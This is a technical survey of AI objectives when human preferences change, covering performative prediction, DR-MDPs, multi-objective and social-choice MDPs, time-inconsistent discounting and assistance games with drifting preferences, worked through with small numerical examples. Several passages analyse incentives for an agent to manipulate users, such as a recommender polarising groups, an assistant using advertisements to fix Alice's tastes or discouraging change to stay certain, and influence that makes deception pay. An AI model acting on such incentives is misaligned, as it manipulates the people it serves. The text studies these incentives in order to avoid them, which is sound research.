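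PR(φ) = E_{Z∼D(φ)} [ loss(Z; φ) ].

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to a video app. Without recommendations, group A clicks on 70% of political videos and group B on 30%. The app shows more politics to people it expects to click, which pushes each group's click rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the predicted rate and 50%. The first model predicts 70% for group A, but after deployment the true rate is 74%. As the company retrains the model on the new rates, the true rate rises to 74.8%, then 74.96%. It converges to 75%, where the prediction matches the behaviour. Group B's rate falls to 25% in the same way.

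The performatively optimal model predicts about 83% for group A, whose members then click about 77% of the time. Although it overestimates their interest, its expected squared error is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188, because people with more extreme habits are easier to predict. A company that chose the model with the lower error after deployment would therefore end up with the one that pushes the two groups further apart.

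Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far the data distribution moves per unit change in φ, γ measures how strongly the loss curves in φ, and β here bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change. A strong reaction can prevent convergence. In one of their examples, every model below ½ makes the outcome 1 and every other model makes it 0, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

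More recent work makes stability look easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight will converge to performative stability, however the population reacts. So a company can reach a stable point without modelling its effect on users. But stability only means that the model fits its users as it has helped to shape them, and they might well have objected beforehand to being changed that way.

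### Preferences that move over many steps

Performative prediction describes how a whole deployed model affects a population, without modeling individual minds. It is this simple because it leaves out memory. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, so they treat a user's first day with a recommender the same as the thousandth.

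In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the new distribution depend on the old one as well as on the model: d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; φ_t). In one version, the population moves a fraction δ of the remaining way towards the distribution D(φ) in each round. With δ = 0.1 and monthly rounds, tastes move 10% of the way after one month and 72% after a year, so a one-month test would miss most of the effect.

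Memory can also make retraining fail to converge. In another of their examples, the outcome is a single number d, the model's prediction of it is φ, and the next outcome is 1 + εd + εφ. Retraining sets φ to the latest d. With ε = 0.6, the outcomes grow without limit (1, 2.2, 3.64, ...), whereas the version without memory, 1 + εφ, settles at 2.5. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a stricter limit on how strongly the population reacts. They also analyse a slower procedure that keeps one model in place until the population settles, then retrains.

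Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model both kinds of change as a mixture, D_t(φ) = (1 − α_t)D(φ) + α_t P_t, where P_t drifts independently of the model and α_t is its share. The stable point then moves over time, and they prove that retraining can follow it. If the population's reaction is weak enough, the total extra loss grows at most in proportion to the distance the stable point travels. Retraining doesn't require an estimate of α_t, so a company can keep its predictions accurate without knowing how much of the change it causes.

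All these versions keep one loss function that measures how well the model predicts, and they have no counterpart to the DR-MDP's R_θ.

### Treating θ as weather

Suppose a modeller gives Bob two modes, influenced and not influenced, that switch by themselves, and lets the agent observe which mode he is in. The first logs come from an agent that influenced him at random half the time. Bob was influenced after half of the steps, whatever his previous mode, so the fitted chain gives him a 50% chance of being influenced at every step. Since actions don't affect this chain, the best plan under the model is to give Bob whatever he currently rates higher. The model predicts an average reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.

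This is the myopic agent's plan, and in reality it keeps Bob in whatever condition he starts in. When the modeller refits the chain to the new logs, the refitted chain has both conditions lasting forever. Its predictions are now perfect, and further retraining changes neither the model nor the plan. But influenced Bob would return to his natural condition one step after the agent stopped influencing him, and the model can't represent this because it predicts the same next condition for both actions.

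Dynamic regret, a common performance measure, also takes the sequence of reward functions as given, even when the agent produced it. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) uses this measure, which is the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy for each episode would earn in that episode. If each of Bob's steps is an episode and he starts out natural, an agent that always influences him has a regret of 110 at the first step and 0 from then on, while an agent that never influences him has no regret. Over a thousand steps, the difference averages 0.11 per step.

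Leaving the agent's influence out of its model has one advantage. An agent that believes Bob changes by himself has no reason to change him to gain later reward, so it leaves natural Bob alone. With a correct active model, designers can see that influenced Bob would return to his natural state if the agent stopped influencing him. But an agent that uses that model to maximise real-time reward will start influencing natural Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead.

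## Multiple objectives, inconsistent discounting and history-dependent preferences

Someone who plans to eat salad tomorrow may order a burger when tomorrow comes. A designer could represent this as a change in θ, but people can also reverse their plans while their tastes stay fixed, because they have several goals or because they discount the future inconsistently. Economists and AI researchers have models for these cases, and some of the models also cover tastes that depend on past behavior.

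### Several objectives at once

A *multi-objective MDP* replaces the single reward of an ordinary MDP with a list of rewards, one for each objective. Suppose Alice's assistant scores each dinner separately for enjoyment and health:

| Dinner | Enjoyment | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 3 |
| Pasta | 5 | 1 |
| Burger | 6 | 0 |

A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If the assistant must pick a single dish, all three are efficient. To choose between them, designers can use *scalarization*, which turns the list of scores into one number, usually a weighted sum. With weight w on enjoyment and 1 − w on health, the salad scores 3 + w and the burger 6w, so the burger wins when w exceeds 0.6.

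The assistant never chooses the pasta, whatever the weight. The pasta comes closest at w = 0.6, where it scores 3.4 and the salad and burger each score 3.6. If the assistant can toss a coin between salad and burger, the average is 5 for enjoyment and 1.5 for health, and the pasta is no longer efficient.

Carroll and colleagues compare scalarization with choosing a trajectory objective U(ξ) for a DR-MDP, because both reduce several standards to one and require a value judgement. However, a multi-objective MDP has a fixed set of objectives, while in a DR-MDP the agent's actions partly determine which evaluations the person comes to hold. If the agent doesn't influence Bob, the influenced Bob never exists, and it is debatable whether his scores should count.

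We can treat natural Bob and influenced Bob as two fixed objectives. Over three steps, constant influence scores −300 for natural Bob and 300 for influenced Bob, while inaction scores 30 and −300. Real-time reward gives constant influence a total of 100 and inaction a total of 30, and no weighted sum of the two objectives with positive weights produces both totals. Real-time reward counts each Bob only at the steps when he exists, so the agent can change how much each objective counts by influencing Bob.

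Fixed weights remove that possibility, but they do not protect Bob from influence. With equal weights, constant influence scores 0 and inaction scores −135, because the objections Bob would have if influenced count even if the agent never influences him.

### Minimax regret

Designers who can't agree on weights might look for a policy that doesn't do too badly under any of the candidate reward functions. Carroll and colleagues discuss one criterion for this, *minimax regret*, which Regan and Boutilier proposed in 2010 for *imprecise-reward MDPs*. In these problems, the designers know only that the right reward function belongs to some set, and the agent can't find out which one by acting. A policy's *regret* under a reward function is the gap between its total reward and the best possible total under that function. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret across the set is smallest.

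Suppose the set contains natural Bob's and influenced Bob's reward functions, and let k be the expected number of times the agent influences Bob over three steps. The regret is 110k by natural Bob's function and 200(3 − k) by influenced Bob's. The maximum regret is lowest when the two regrets are equal, at k ≈ 1.94, so the agent would influence Bob in about two of the three steps on average.

Adding a constant to all of one Bob's scores doesn't affect this result, which is an advantage over real-time reward, but rescaling the scores does. If the designers multiply natural Bob's scores by ten, his preferences between policies stay the same, but k falls to about 0.46. Carroll and colleagues object that minimax regret needs this kind of comparison between selves, which someone could always set to favour manipulation.

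The criterion also suits a different problem, the imprecise-reward MDP, in which better information about the person could reveal the right reward function. The designers already know both of Bob's reward functions, and each describes him correctly at some time.

### Votes that change the voters

Groups face a similar problem when their decisions change their members' opinions. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) uses the example of MoveOn, an American advocacy group. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' views about that cause and others are likely to shift, which affects what it should campaign for next.

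They model this as a *social-choice MDP*. The state is the list of every member's current ranking of the alternatives, and an action selects one alternative. Each member's ranking then changes with probabilities that depend on that ranking and the selected alternative. A deterministic policy picks a winner for every possible list of rankings, so it is also a voting rule. Designers can therefore check it against the standards of voting theory.

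The designer also supplies a reward function. Parkes and Procaccia suggest one that gives a reward only if the group selects a *Condorcet winner*, meaning an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. This is a natural choice for an advocacy group, which has more power when its members are united. But Parkes and Procaccia warn that maximising long-run reward may lead to a policy that violates basic standards of voting. Carroll and colleagues add that the policy may begin with choices everyone dislikes if these bring the members into agreement later.

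A small example shows how. Three members rank four causes:

| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

Suppose a group has three members. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and everyone prefers C to D, so there is no Condorcet winner. A campaign for D would go so badly that all three members would rank A first from then on. The other campaigns would leave their rankings unchanged. The designer earns 1 each time the group selects a Condorcet winner, with a discount factor of 0.9. Choosing D once and then always choosing A earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while every policy that avoids D earns 0. The best policy therefore starts with D, even though all three members prefer C to D.

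As a remedy, Parkes and Procaccia look for the best policy among those that meet a chosen standard. One such standard forbids the group to select an alternative if there is another that every member prefers, which rules out D here. Finding the best policy can be hard because n members and m alternatives give (m!)ⁿ states, already 13,824 in this example. But if there are few alternatives, and the members fall into a few types within which rankings change in the same way, it is enough to count how many members of each type hold each ranking. The computing time then grows only polynomially with the number of members.

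This standard limits what the group may choose, but not how its choices may change people. If a campaign for C had the same effect as the one for D, the designer could steer the members towards A and still meet the standard. The standard could also be too strict, because members might accept one unpopular campaign in exchange for lasting unity. Their rankings don't show whether they would, since they rank only causes and not the futures that follow from them.

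The objective can also be welfare instead of consensus. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) identify conditions under which the reward function of such an MDP agrees with utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Carroll and colleagues suspect that objectives in this line of work could still create unwanted incentives for influence, since the group's choices shape the preferences that later determine the reward.

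### Reversals without a change of taste

A person with a single goal can also disagree with their earlier self. Robert Strotz studied this in 1955, asking why people save too little for retirement and then regret it. As Carroll and colleagues recount, he showed that only exponential discounting, which applies the same factor γ to each step of delay, produces plans that a person will still want to follow later.

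Economists often represent the alternative with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. A reward now has weight 1, and a reward t steps away has weight βδᵗ. The number δ is an ordinary discount factor, while β, when it is below 1, marks down everything that isn't immediate. (This β has nothing to do with the β of Boltzmann-rational choice.) With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, suppose a person can have either 10 at step one or 15 at step two:

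| When the person judges | 10 at step one | 15 at step two |
|---|---|---|
| Step zero | 5 | 7.5 |
| Step one | 10 | 7.5 |

At step zero the person prefers to wait for the reward of 15, but at step one they take the 10 because it has become immediate. Their tastes and discounting rule are the same at both steps.

The person's response depends on whether they foresee this. Suppose they can also take 6 at step zero and give up both later rewards.

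- With *naive planning*, the person expects to follow the plan they prefer now. They compare 6 with 7.5, decide to wait for the 15, and then take the 10 at step one. By the standards of step zero, that outcome is worth only 5.
- With *commitment*, the person arranges at step zero to make the 10 unavailable. They get the 15, which is worth 7.5 to them at step zero.
- With *consistent planning*, the person considers only plans that they would actually carry out. They know they would take the 10 at step one, so they compare 6 with 5 and take the 6.

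Strotz described the last two as remedies, and Robert Pollak later corrected Strotz's analysis. The consistent planner gets a total reward of 6 and the naive planner gets 10, so foresight helps when judged from step zero but not when we simply add up the rewards. Even when tastes are fixed, we have to choose the point in time from which to judge the outcome.

An AI assistant could serve as a commitment device. Alice might ask her assistant to refuse any future order for unhealthy food because she expects to give too much weight to immediate pleasure when she orders. If her tastes are still the same when she places such an order, refusing it carries out her plan. If she has since come to care less about her health, refusing it enforces a preference she no longer holds. The assistant may not be able to tell from the order alone which is true.

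Carroll and colleagues report that much of the economic work after Strotz followed him in explaining apparent changes of preference by discounting. They accept that discounting predicts behaviour well in many of the settings economists study, but not all. It also can't represent Bob's case, where his two selves disagree about what is good and not just about how much delay matters.

### Two consistent goals that make an inconsistent plan

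Reversals can occur even if every goal uses exponential discounting. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who must work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 by a "play" objective with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 by a "work" objective with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

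| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so they play again. They end up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The theorem uses four requirements:

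- *Expected utility*: preferences between uncertain futures obey the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so the agent can rank futures by the average of a numerical value.
- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent ranks tomorrow's plans today in the same way that it will rank them tomorrow.
- *Pareto indifference*: if two futures are equally good by every objective, they are equally good overall.
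- *Technical conditions*: the method works for any set of objectives, and every objective can make a difference to the result.

By Harsanyi's theorem, expected utility and Pareto indifference imply that the overall value is a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ with constant weights. Each objective has its own discount factor, so today the agent values tomorrow's plans at w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Tomorrow, it will rank the same plans by w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Dynamic consistency requires the first expression to equal the second multiplied by some common factor γ. Since V₁ and V₂ can vary separately, this is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. If the discount factors differ, no method with constant weights can satisfy all four requirements.

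The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. In the example, both weights start at 1, and on the second day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more before working forever is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person works, as planned.

The reward now depends on the past as well as the current state and action, which is what *non-Markovian* means in Pitis's title. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective to make the problem an ordinary MDP again. When the discount factors are constant, as here, those numbers depend only on how many steps have passed. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action, in which case the numbers depend on what the agent did.

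One way to avoid the theorem is to give up one of its requirements. Pitis considers whether all objectives should share one "objective" discount factor, which would remove the conflict, but leaves the question open. Dynamic consistency also has a drawback, because it lets the preferences at the first step govern all later ones, and Pitis argues that people should not be stuck with their ancestors' preferences.

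To reduce the influence of the inherited weights, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, which mixes them with the person's current weights. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the inherited weights to keep. In a numerical example, the person gradually stops wanting to play right away and comes to value playing once every ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the person's preferences at the first step. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 by the same preferences, about 3% less, but it gives the person the occasional play they later want. With η = 0, the agent plays for the first five steps, and the value falls to 2.635.

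The preferences in this example follow a fixed schedule whatever the agent does. Historical discounting controls how quickly an agent defers to new preferences, but it doesn't determine whether the agent is allowed to cause them.

### A state for remembered preferences

Changing weights are one way the past can affect preferences. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a more general theory of people whose tastes and attitudes to risk depend on what they have experienced and consumed. Putting the full history in the state, as the reduction theorem for DR-MDPs does, makes the state grow with every step, so Haskell asks how much of the history the model needs.

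The answer is a *preference-augmented state*. It treats two histories as the same if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same physical state.
2. Every plan for the future has the same value after either history.
3. They still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

Habit formation is a simple example. Suppose Alice enjoys chocolate only to the extent that she eats more than she is used to. Her habit level starts at 2, and each evening it moves halfway towards the amount she ate. If she eats four pieces and then two, her habit rises to 3 and then falls to 2.5. If she eats two and then three, it stays at 2 and then rises to 2.5. Both histories leave her with the same habit, so a model that records her habit need not also record what she ate. Haskell proves that the preference-augmented state is the smallest adequate summary of the history, meaning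 that any other adequate summary must make at least the same distinctions.

With this state x, the best value J at time t satisfies a version of Bellman's equation:

J_t(x) = max over c of W_t( x, c, M_t( x, J_{t+1}(x′) ) ).

Here c is current consumption and x′ is the next preference-augmented state, which may be uncertain. The function M reduces the possible future values to a single number, and W combines that number with current consumption. If neither function depends on the past, M is the ordinary average, and W adds discounted future value to current enjoyment, the result is the standard Bellman equation.

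Suppose Alice has six pieces of chocolate for two evenings and doesn't discount. Eating four and then two gives her (4 − 2) + (2 − 3) = 1. Eating two and then four gives her (2 − 2) + (4 − 2) = 2, so she does better by eating fewer pieces first. If her habit stayed at 2, both orders would give 2. The state also has to include the number of pieces left, because Haskell's recursion needs this number to determine which choices are available.

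If θ is Alice's habit level, this calculation uses the real-time reward objective, since each evening is scored by the habit she has that evening. That seems reasonable for chocolate, but in Haskell's theory this objective follows partly from an axiom, dynamic consistency, which here means that a person always agrees with their future self once the next state is known. Bob's case violates the axiom because natural Bob disagrees with influenced Bob. The person who wants to wait for the 15 and then takes the 10 violates it too.

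The theory also assumes that people can compare lives with different pasts, such as the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one. Nobody makes such choices in practice, because each person has only one past. Haskell starts from these comparisons because, without extra structure, preferences formed after different histories would be hard to connect.

Haskell then divides the remembered part of the state into beliefs and tastes. Beliefs affect only M, the evaluation of uncertain futures, while tastes affect only W, the evaluation of current consumption and of the future relative to the present. Alice's chocolate habit is a taste, and her estimate of the chance of rain is a belief. The division is possible if the same set of possible memories is available in every physical state and any difference between memories shows up in M or W. The result also depends on some modelling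 choices, including which memories in different physical states count as the same.

Beliefs can change tastes even after the division. In one of Haskell's examples, optimism about the future raises the standard by which a person later judges their life, so good news now makes them harder to satisfy later. An assistant that made Alice more optimistic would therefore also change her θ.

Some states belong to both M and W. Haskell's example is anxiety, which is a person's subjective probability of disaster and also directly lowers their well-being. Haskell points out that behaviour may reflect either. This harm does not depend on what the person consumes, so it would not change their ranking of plans from a given history. An observer could infer from their choices that they expect a disaster, but not how much the anxiety hurts.

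### What would tell the models apart

An observer who sees a person choose the burger after planning on salad can't tell which of these models fits. Asking the same question on different dates, with the delays held constant, can help distinguish them. A present-biased person whose tastes are stable will prefer 15 in two months to 10 in one month whether they answer in January or June, while a person whose θ has changed may not. Finding out whether the agent caused a change also requires variation in its actions, as with the news app. A later section covers how to infer present bias from behaviour.

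| Model | What varies | What the agent can affect | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective MDP | The results for each fixed objective | The world, but not the objectives | People make the same trade-offs whatever happened before |
| Imprecise-reward MDP | The designers' candidates for one fixed reward function | The world, but not the set of candidates | One reward function fits a person's answers from every date |
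| Social-choice MDP | Each member's ranking | Rankings, through the alternatives it selects | Rankings shift differently after different selections |
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | The delay before each reward | When the person chooses, and whether they can commit | Choices reverse as a reward comes close, but not between dates when the delays are the same |
| Pitis's changing weights | The weights on fixed objectives | The weights, if discount factors depend on its actions | Choices in the same situation depend on how long ago the plan began |
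| Haskell's preference-augmented state | Remembered beliefs and tastes | Memory, through what the person consumes or experiences | People in the same situation choose differently after different pasts, but still endorse their earlier plans |
| DR-MDP | The reward parameter θ | θ, if the change is active | Answers shift after some of the agent's actions, and earlier and later selves may disagree about the same step |

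## Assisting a person whose hidden preferences drift

In a DR-MDP, the agent can see the person's current θ. An assistant that orders Alice's dinners sees only her choices and has to infer θ from them, even though θ may be changing. The usual model for inferring θ while helping someone is the *assistance game*, but most versions keep θ constant.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for two players, the person and the agent. It runs as follows:

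1. Chance draws a starting world state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know.
2. The person sees θ and the agent does not.
3. At each step both players see the world state s, choose actions a_H and a, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a; θ).
4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on both actions, while θ stays as it was.

Since both players receive the person's reward, the agent gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it. The designers don't have to add a bonus for learning or teaching.

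In one of their examples, a person makes two items and an agent then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The agent can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and it initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. If the agent assumes the person chose as they would when working alone, it concludes from the two paperclips that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the agent concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the agent's.

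So a choice can also communicate information, and what the agent can infer from it depends on what the person would have done under every other θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. This dependence makes misreadings harmful. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) found that purely communicative strategies in a related game can perform arbitrarily badly if the agent decodes actions differently from how the person encodes them. A later section on equilibrium covers how two players might settle on a shared reading.

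### Treating the person as part of the environment

If the person follows a fixed rule π_H(a_H | s, θ), the game simplifies to a POMDP, because only the agent has decisions to make. The state is the pair (s, θ), with θ hidden. The agent observes the person's actions, and the transition probabilities include the person's response to whatever the agent does.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) introduces the *hidden-goal MDP*, in which a person picks a goal the agent can't see, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the agent watches and helps. The person's rule for choosing actions need not be optimal, but it can't include deliberate teaching in response to the agent's strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a player in a game with the agent.

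Another reduction does not assume a fixed strategy for the person. Instead, a hypothetical coordinator gives both players their instructions before anyone sees θ. The coordinator also faces a POMDP, but must specify the person's action for every possible θ. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the number of options therefore grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With two dishes and 20 possible values, there are more than a million possible instructions for the person alone. The original proof also assumes that the person's only private information is the initial value of θ. A person whose θ drifts keeps receiving new private information, so the proof would need to be extended.

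Even when the person doesn't change, helping them is hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues prove that solving hidden-goal MDPs is in general as hard as solving POMDPs (PSPACE-complete), even when the outcome of every action is certain. But the proof uses people whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late to help. In a narrower model, the agent's help never hurts and a competent person accepts it whenever it is useful. In that model, an agent that always offers the help most likely to be useful misses, on average, no more opportunities than the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. If the goal is one of 1,024 equally likely folders, that limit is 10.

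In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a much larger assistance problem. Their agent helps a person build a house in a version of the game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and a search algorithm uses both predictions to choose the agent's actions. A simulated person needed 245 block placements and removals when working alone and 179 with the agent, which built about a quarter of the house. Human participants rated the agent's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an agent trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, the agent often removed the rest.

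The plan stays the same throughout each episode, and the participants in the human study could see it on their screens. Robots that learn from physical corrections usually rely on a similar assumption, that the person's objective is fixed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) let people push a robot arm to show it, for example, how to carry a coffee mug. They note that people's objectives can change from day to day, but their POMDP holds the objective θ constant.

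### Adding drift

To let θ change, we replace the constant with a *transition kernel* K, which gives the probability of each next θ. The kernel is K(θ′ | θ) for passive change and K(θ′ | θ, a) for active change, where it also depends on the agent's action a and perhaps on the world state. *NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, already allows active change in its notation, because the probability of the person's next goal can depend on what the helper does.

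The agent then revises its posterior b_t in two stages at every step. First it predicts how θ may have moved:

b⁻_{t+1}(θ′) = Σ_θ K(θ′ | θ, a_t) · b_t(θ).

Then it observes the person's choice c and updates the prediction:

b_{t+1}(θ′) = P(c | θ′) · b⁻_{t+1}(θ′) / Σ_{θ″} P(c | θ″) · b⁻_{t+1}(θ″).

With a constant θ, the first stage changes nothing.

Suppose Alice is in either a salad phase or a burger phase. Once a month the assistant lets her order for herself, and she picks the dish that fits her phase 90% of the time. A salad is nine times as likely in a salad phase as in a burger phase, so each salad multiplies the odds of a salad phase by 9 and each burger divides them by 9. If the assistant starts from even odds and assumes that her phase, θ, never changes, ten salads in a row bring the odds to 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If Alice then switches to burgers, ten burgers only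 bring the odds back to even. The assistant doesn't consider a burger phase more likely until the eleventh burger, almost a year after the switch.

Now suppose the agent assumes a 5% chance of switching each month. A probability p of a salad phase becomes 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) before each new order. The odds after ten salads are then only about 152 to 1, and two burgers are enough to reverse them:

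| Assumed chance of switching | Salad phase after ten salads | After one burger | After two burgers | Burgers needed to favour a burger phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.9% | 4 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 90.7% | 49.7% | 2 |
| 5% | 99.3% | 65.2% | 16.3% | 2 |
| 20% | 97.0% | 28.5% | 6.1% | 1 |

The agent does not need a precise switching rate to do much better than one that assumes no change. But an agent that responds quickly to change can also detect a change that hasn't happened. If Alice never leaves her salad phase, she still orders a burger 10% of the time, so any two of her orders have a 1% chance of both being burgers. When both are, an agent that assumes 5% switching would wrongly conclude that she had changed.

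The agent's model of Alice will also contain errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that repeated filtering can amplify small errors in the model or the posterior. Drift gives some protection. With a 5% chance of switching, the prediction stage shrinks any gap between two posteriors by a tenth, although the next update can widen it again.

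An agent can also track a changing reward without a kernel by giving recent evidence more weight. With Alice's fifty burger ratings of +6 in spring and fifty of −6 in autumn, an estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new rating turns negative after seven autumn ratings and ends at −5.94. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also uses a constant step size to track a reward that jumps according to an unknown Markov chain. Weighting recent evidence is simpler than running a full filter, but the agent can't use it to predict how an action will change θ.

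### Why the agent has to keep asking

Drift also changes what the agent should do. Suppose the assistant now chooses Alice's dinner every month and learns nothing from her reaction. It earns 1 if the dinner fits her phase and 0 if not. It can also ask her which phase she is in, and she answers truthfully.

Without an answer, the assistant is right half the time. If θ is constant, one answer makes it right every month from then on, so the answer is worth 0.5 a month for as long as the arrangement lasts. However much the question costs, it pays for itself eventually. With a 5% chance of switching, the answer is still correct n months later with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 67% after ten months. Its total value over a guess is

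0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5.

An assistant should therefore never ask Alice a question if asking takes away as much reward as five good dinners give her. If asking takes away one good dinner's worth, the best plan is to ask every eight months, which gives her an average net reward of about 0.73 a month.

Fern and colleagues' bound on missed opportunities fails for the same reason. If a person has one of two equally likely goals and never changes it, the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty and has no more to resolve after that. A 5% chance of switching goals at each step adds about 0.29 bits per step, or almost 29 bits over a hundred steps, so the agent never finishes learning.

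*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a robot that packs objects with a person. The planner decides when the robot should ask for a preference, learn a skill or leave a task to the person. The robot asks if the cost of asking, plus the expected cost of the remaining tasks once it has the answer, is no higher than their expected cost without it. Compared with the best alternative, the planner cut total costs by 12 to 20% in simulation and by 23% on a physical conveyor. The robot learns each preference from a single answer that never goes out of date. For a person whose preferences drift, the same rule would overestimate the value of an answer, because it leaves out the cost of having to ask again.

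### When the agent can move θ

If change is active, the assistant can influence Alice's preferences instead of asking about them. Suppose it can show her a burger advertisement that guarantees a burger phase the following month without reducing reward. By advertising every month and always ordering burgers, it earns a reward of 1 a month after the first, compared with 0.73 for the best schedule of questions. Its posterior is also fully confident and correct. But without the advertisements, Alice would have been in a salad phase about half the time, and the assistant has learned nothing about when those phases would have occurred.

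The assistant can gain even without choosing a phase for her. If it keeps her routine so steady that her chance of switching falls from 5% to 1%, the most an answer can be worth rises from 5 to 25, so it has a reason to discourage new restaurants, friends or hobbies that might change her tastes. Designers sometimes reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty. This would strengthen the incentives both to choose her phase and to keep it from changing, because the assistant can become certain about θ by controlling it.

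These incentives come from the reward term. In an assistance game, the reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a; θ). As long as θ is constant, it doesn't matter whether the reward uses the person's initial, current or final θ. When θ can change, modellers usually replace it with θ_t, and so choose real-time reward, one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

Letting preferences drift also weakens one of the main arguments for assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that these games remove the incentive to deceive, because the agent's reward depends on what the person really wants rather than on their feedback. An agent gains nothing by tricking someone into approving a badly built house. But if reward is based on the person's current preferences, θ_t, the agent gains by getting them to want a simpler house, because the new preference is real.

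### Learning to cooperate while preferences change

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game in which the person's preference θ may be different in every round. In each round, the person sees the current preference θ(t) and acts, the agent sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They start with no shared language, so they have to learn what the person's actions mean.

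Their measure of success compares the players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy tells the person which action to take for each θ, and the other tells the agent how to respond to each action. For a number α between 0 and 1, the *α-assistance regret* over T rounds is

α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ(t)) − Σ_t r(π_H^{(t)}, π_A^{(t)}; θ(t)),

where π_H^{(t)} and π_A^{(t)} are the policies that the players actually used in round t.

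Suppose Alice has two buttons for telling the assistant what she wants. Over 100 evenings she wants salad 50 times, burgers 40 times and pasta 10 times. The best fixed code uses one button for salad and the other for burgers, and satisfies her 90 times. The standard in the main results is a fraction α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, of that total, which here is about 57 evenings.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret grows roughly as T^{3/4}. If the players agree beforehand on which sequences of the person's actions stand for which policies, the regret grows only as roughly √T. When the number of rounds grows 16-fold, the average shortfall per round halves in the first case and falls to a quarter in the second. No efficient algorithm can achieve comparable guarantees for a larger α unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is because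 choosing the code is hard. If each dish suits several of Alice's moods, the players have to cover as many moods as possible with only two dishes, and a better approximation to this kind of problem is known to be hard to compute.

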